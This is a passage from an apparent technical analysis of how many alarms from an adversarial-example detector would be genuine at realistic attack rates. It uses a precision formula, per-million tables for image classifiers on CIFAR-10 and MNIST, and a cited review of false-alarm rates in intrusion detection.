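Test sets contain far more attacks than most operators will ever see. If a share $\pi$ of real inputs are transferred attacks that fool the target, and the detector has recall $R$ and false-alarm rate $r$, the share of alarms that are genuine is

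$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)\, r}.$$

With one attack in 1,000 inputs, the FGSM alarm models would produce the following per million inputs, using the recalls recovered earlier:

| Target | Recall | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Genuine alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KerasExC (CIFAR-10) | 0.48 | 0.19 | 480 | 189,810 | about 1 in 400 |
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.76 | 0.02 | 760 | 19,980 | about 1 in 27 |

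The published false-alarm rate of 0.02 is rounded, so the figure for LeNet could be from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 35.

Better recall would hardly help, because even if the KerasExC model caught every attack, only about 1 alarm in 190 would be genuine. If it kept its recall of 0.48 but flagged only one benign image in 1,000, about 1 alarm in 3 would be genuine.

Very low false-alarm rates are hard to achieve. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) repeats Stefan Axelsson's warning from 2000 that systems for detecting intruders in computer networks need a very low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. According to Erbacher, most machine-learning systems for this purpose still had false-alarm rates of about 1 in 100, and only rare exceptions reached 1 in 1,000.

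The rate of one attack in 1,000 inputs is only an example, and an operator should use their own estimate. If the rounded rates are right, at one attack in 100 inputs about 1 alarm in 40 would be genuine on KerasExC, and between 1 in 3 and 1 in 4 on LeNet.

If one input in 1,000 is an attack and a human expert spends one minute on each image DLA flags, the expert would need about 350 hours to review the alarms from a million inputs on LeNet and 3,200 hours on KerasExC. DLA would still miss 240 of the 1,000 attacks on LeNet and 520 on KerasExC.
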